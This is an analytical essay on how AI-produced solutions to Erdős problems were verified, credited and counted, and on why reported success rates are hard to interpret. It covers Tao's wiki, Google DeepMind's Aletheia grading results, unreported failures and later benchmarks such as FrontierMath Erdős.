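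There is even less evidence of how the proof of #729 was checked. *Problem #729* names Barreto and Leeham, and Sothanaphan's account of the solution reports no judgement by Tao. Tao's comments on #728 don't apply to #729, because he was discussing that particular proof, its history and the related literature.

### Human input and prompting

The misunderstanding over #728 concerned the factor k! in the condition a! b! | n! k!. GPT-5.2 Pro's first argument dropped this factor. Without it, Erdős's 1968 bound limits the gap, so the proof had to keep k! to allow an arbitrarily large C. Barreto and Tao had both noticed this, and when the second proof kept the factor, it looked as if a person had pointed it out to the model.

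A participant in the Hacker News discussion quotes Barreto's explanation that he had only asked whether the model could solve the problem with C arbitrarily large. The model then found the discarded factor and repaired its own proof. "I did not need to provide that observation," Barreto wrote. His explanation and Tao's support settled the matter.

Barreto's question stated the goal, which the forum's participants had worked out. This is presumably the "feedback" in Tao's post. The question contained no step of the proof, so it seems fair to call the proof autonomous, though not the formulation of the problem.

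For #729, Sothanaphan says that AI solved it "again autonomously", and Feng and colleagues list it among eight problems that language models solved fully autonomously. Barreto co-wrote that paper, so the list is not independent confirmation. Neither source gives the prompts.

It would be useful to know whether the prompt for #729 included the then four-day-old proof of #728, because the remaining step is short given that proof. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had produced the earlier proof, so reusing it would not count as human help, but it would make #729 a much smaller achievement than solving the problem from scratch.

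The evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro solved #397 on its own is Somani's statement that he pasted in the problem and came back to a full solution. Feng and colleagues leave #397 off their list of autonomous solutions only because the list excludes rediscoveries. In their experiment, Aletheia found the same identity before the team's mathematicians began grading its answers. This makes Somani's account more credible, because it shows that a model could find the identity without a human hint.

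The figure of 15 minutes for the model's thinking time comes from press accounts and is unconfirmed. TechCrunch reported it, and Delante repeats it as "approximately 15 minutes" without a source. A transcript of Somani's session could confirm it, since ChatGPT normally shows how long a model spent on an answer.

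## How the results were recorded and what the record can show

Delante reports that the status of #397 on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "DISPROVED (LEAN)" after Somani's solution. The identity in that solution counts as a disproof rather than a proof only because of how Erdős and Graham phrased the question. "LEAN" means that a Lean version of the solution exists, regardless of who or what found it.

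People also formalise proofs that mathematicians found decades ago, so counting these labels doesn't give the number of AI solutions. In the snapshot of 17 October 2026 that Willems uses, 313 of the 576 resolved problems have a Lean version: 183 of the 336 proved, 97 of the 139 disproved, and 33 of the 101 solved in some other way.

The labels also make it harder to say how many problems are unsolved. "Falsifiable" marks an unsolved problem that a finite counterexample could disprove, and "verifiable" marks one that a finite example could prove. For a "decidable" problem, only a finite computation remains. Huschenbeth (2026) pointed out in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the site colours "open", "falsifiable" and "verifiable" problems red, the colour for unsolved problems, but not "decidable" ones. Anyone who quotes a success rate on "open" problems must first decide which of these labels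 count as open.

Below the label, the page gives credit in a sentence or two, naming ChatGPT and Aristotle as the tools for #729 and only ChatGPT for #397. Neither credit specifies the model, although GPT-5.2 Pro and the free version of ChatGPT differ greatly. Google DeepMind's copy of the remarks on #397 also omits the 2012 olympiad problem, so a reader of only that page would take Somani's solution to be the first.

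Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, a page stored in June 2026, has fields where visitors can say that they like the problem, want to collaborate on it, find it difficult or tractable, or are formalising the results. It has no field for failed attempts.

### The wiki and Google DeepMind's classification

Tao's AI contributions wiki is more informative about AI, with tables that give the system, the date and the outcome. The first section is for AI solutions with no known precedent, though it also lists partial results and some failures. If somebody finds an older solution, the entry moves to the second section. The wiki treats human-AI collaborations separately and marks results not yet assessed as pending.

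Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Pro Cracks 729th Erdős Problem in Major AI Reasoning Leap* reports that the row for #729 lists GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, January 2026, and "Full solution (Lean)". Aigazine's *AI Solves 2 Erdős Problems Autonomously Using GPT-5.2 Pro* describes the same table and adds that the solution drew on related literature and was still under review. Aigazine is a news aggregator, and the "leap" in the first title is its own interpretation. The row supports only the claim that two AI systems produced a complete, formalised solution. Under the wiki's rules, #397 belongs in the second section because of the olympiad problem and the 2013 article.

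Feng and colleagues draw the same distinction under different names. They call a result an "autonomous resolution" if the AI found the first correct solution, and an "independent rediscovery" if its solution was later found in the literature. Two further categories cover partial solutions and cases where the AI only located a published answer. They list #397 as an independent rediscovery and #729 as an autonomous resolution, along with #205, #281, #401, #543, #652, #728 and #1051.

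These eight autonomous resolutions differ in significance. Three of them, #401, #728 and #729, use closely related arguments, and #652 follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues consider only #1051 slightly non-trivial and of somewhat broader interest. Their experts think that none of the four new results from their system, Aletheia, would make a research paper, and that some are at the level of student exercises.

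The count of new results also kept falling. The team at one stage thought that Aletheia had produced nine novel solutions. They claimed five in the first public version of the paper and four in the version of 5 February 2026, because an earlier solution to #935 surfaced after publication. This raised the number of answers already in the literature from eight to nine. Feng and colleagues attribute all of these reductions to solutions found in the literature, not to mathematical errors.

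### How #281 changed category

A week after #397, Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Tao put the solution in the first section of the wiki, but it was later moved out of that section.

The problem concerns an infinite list of moduli n₁ < n₂ < …. For each modulus, choose a remainder, and call an integer covered if it leaves the chosen remainder when divided by at least one modulus. Suppose that the uncovered integers have density 0 for every choice of remainders. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every ε > 0, there must be a k such that the first k moduli already leave a density of less than ε uncovered, again for every choice of remainders.

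This needs proof because density is not always preserved in the limit. For every k, the integers above k have density 1 among the positive integers, but no integer is above every k. GPT-5.2 Pro ruled out a similar failure here using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change over time.

KoishiChan, who had also searched for precedents to #728, then found a much older way to reach the answer. A theorem by C. A. Rogers shows that, for any finite list of moduli, the uncovered density is largest when every remainder is 0. With moduli 2 and 4, for example, remainders 0 and 0 leave the odd numbers uncovered, with density 1/2, while remainders 1 and 0 leave only the numbers of the form 4j + 2, with density 1/4.

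So only the case where every remainder is 0 matters, and in that case the covered integers are the multiples of the moduli. Harold Davenport and Erdős had dealt with that case in 1936. Their result implies that if the multiples of all the moduli have density 1, then the density of the multiples of the first k moduli tends to 1 as k grows. The uncovered density therefore tends to 0, and by Rogers's theorem no other choice of remainders leaves a larger density uncovered.

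Rogers's theorem appeared in a 1966 book by Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth. Rogers never published it separately, and few later papers cite it. Erdős seems to have overlooked the theorem's connection to the problem when he and Graham posed it in 1980.

Tao moved #281 to the second section but noted that the AI's proof was rather different from the one in the literature. Feng and colleagues, who knew about the precedent, kept #281 among the autonomous resolutions and mentioned the difference in a footnote. Both decisions are defensible, because the answer was already implicit in published work but this proof apparently hadn't been published. As a result, two people counting "AI solutions" from these two records will get different totals even if they agree on the facts.

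Entries mostly move from new to already known, because a search can find a precedent but can't prove that none exists. For this reason Feng and colleagues call their initial classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty". The classification of #729 remains provisional, though each search that finds no precedent makes it somewhat more secure.

They also say that, in their experience, mathematicians now very rarely announce a result that somebody has already published. They think this happens so often with AI work on Erdős problems partly because the solutions are so simple.

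### Successes without a denominator

According to a caveat on Tao's wiki, the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Some are central and extremely hard, while many others have had little attention. Telling them apart usually takes an expert review of the literature, but one sign of a neglected problem is that Erdős stated it only once and hardly anyone followed it up. #729 and #397 nearly fit this description because Erdős returned to each idea only once and neither problem had the long record of partial results typical of a famous conjecture.

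Lists of solved problems have another defect, which Tao (2026) described in a post on 17 January. People who try an AI tool on an open problem and make no progress have little reason to report it, and such reports rarely spread on social media. The results the public hears about are therefore heavily skewed towards successes.

Suppose that a model solves 1 per cent of the problems it is given, and that 300 people each give it one. About three of them will get a solution and post it, and the other 297 will probably say nothing. The posts alone would not distinguish this model from one that succeeds every time. The records of #729 and #397 also contain only the attempts that worked, so the number of unsuccessful attempts is unknown.

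#729 wasn't a random trial in any case. Once #728 had a solution, #729 was an obvious next target, and its chance of success was presumably much higher than that of a problem picked blindly from the list.

### What two attempts at a rate found

Tao recommended a database that Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had set up to record failures as well as successes. Its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, documents attempts made mostly by GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved #729 and #397. Tao put the true success rate at "a percentage point or two". At that rate, the more than 600 open problems would still yield roughly 6 to 12 solutions or more. He added that the successes were concentrated among the easier problems and did not yet suggest that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

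The rate is rounded, and Tao didn't give the number of attempts behind it. It also depends on which entries one counts. On the website, "solved" means only that the model claimed to have a solution. Reviewers can then label an answer as accepted, incorrect, partial or trivial, among other things. "Technicality" is for answers that satisfy the wording but miss the intended problem, and "known" is for those that reproduce an existing result. Somani's answer to #397 would probably be labelled "known" today, though a reviewer might reasonably have accepted it as new on 11 January.

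Google DeepMind's run of December 2025 has exact numbers at every stage. Aletheia attempted all 700 problems then marked open, and its built-in verifier, which checks arguments in ordinary language, passed 212 of the answers as possibly correct. Human graders could not give a definite verdict on 12 of these, for example because the question was open-ended. The remaining 200 break down as follows:

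| Verdict | Answers | Share of 200 graded | Share of 700 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% | 19.6% |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% | 7.1% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% | 1.9% |

The success rate depends on which answers are counted. Feng and colleagues report 6.5 per cent, which describes how reliable an answer was once the verifier had approved it. For someone who picks an open problem and asks for a solution, 1.9 per cent is the more relevant figure. That figure might be slightly low, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and some of them may have been right.

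Only two of the 13, or about 0.3 per cent of the 700, were complete first solutions, the category in which Feng and colleagues put #729. Two more were partial solutions, four were rediscoveries like #397, and in five cases Aletheia had identified a published answer. So the 1.9 per cent is close to Tao's estimate, but most of it comes from problems that had already been solved.

These figures don't include human labour. Feng and colleagues point out that claims about AI "accelerating science" usually leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers and searching for precedents. The longest and hardest step in their project was finding out whether a correct answer was new and addressed the right question.

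### What later models could do

The January rates do not apply to current models. GPT-5.2 Pro and the December version of Aletheia are now about a year old, and newer systems have solved kinds of problems that those two did not.

One of the first clear signs was #1196, which Price gave to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of integers in which no member divides another, such as {6, 10, 15}. Erdős and two co-authors had asked whether, when every member a is at least x, the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set is at most 1 plus an error that tends to zero as x grows. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

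Mathematicians who had previously worked on #1196 began by restating it in terms of probability. GPT-5.4 Pro kept the original formulation, but Tao told Nature that its proof implicitly linked the integers to probability. He thought that this connection, which involves Markov processes, could be a contribution well beyond this problem. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the result "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Price, Tao, Barreto and five others later wrote a paper about it. By contrast, the method used to solve #729 came from existing work.

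In May 2026, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* that an agent that writes its proofs directly in Lean had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5 per cent, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. However, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 items were formal statements, including parts and variants of the same problem. The nine successes belong to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

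The rate had barely changed since January, but this is weak evidence about progress because the agent had to complete a Lean proof, and a prose argument would not have counted. In the same month OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture (#90), which concerns how often the distance 1 can occur among n points in the plane. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark, considers the AI solutions to #90, #146 and #183 a "watershed moment". All three problems were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers.

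He objected that the problems vary too much in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure until his website popularised them, and were solved by straightforward modifications of known techniques. For a better test, he chose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, including only those whose solution would be worthy of a high-level journal if a person had produced it. The resulting benchmark, published by Epoch AI, has 68 conjectures drawn from 65 problems.

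Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or two conjectures, and the others scored zero. The January successes came mostly from the easier problems on the list. Bloom had excluded all of those, so GPT-6 Astra's score should not be read as roughly the same performance as GPT-5.2 Pro's one or two per cent in January.

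Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Tao's remark that the median problem was out of reach was reasonable in January, but it no longer holds now that a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty has been solved within about three months.

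Epoch AI counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and includes its own attempts with larger budgets, so that quarter is not a success rate for any single model. Unreported failures also remain a problem. When OpenAI announced ten results in August and put the cost of each below $2,000, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.
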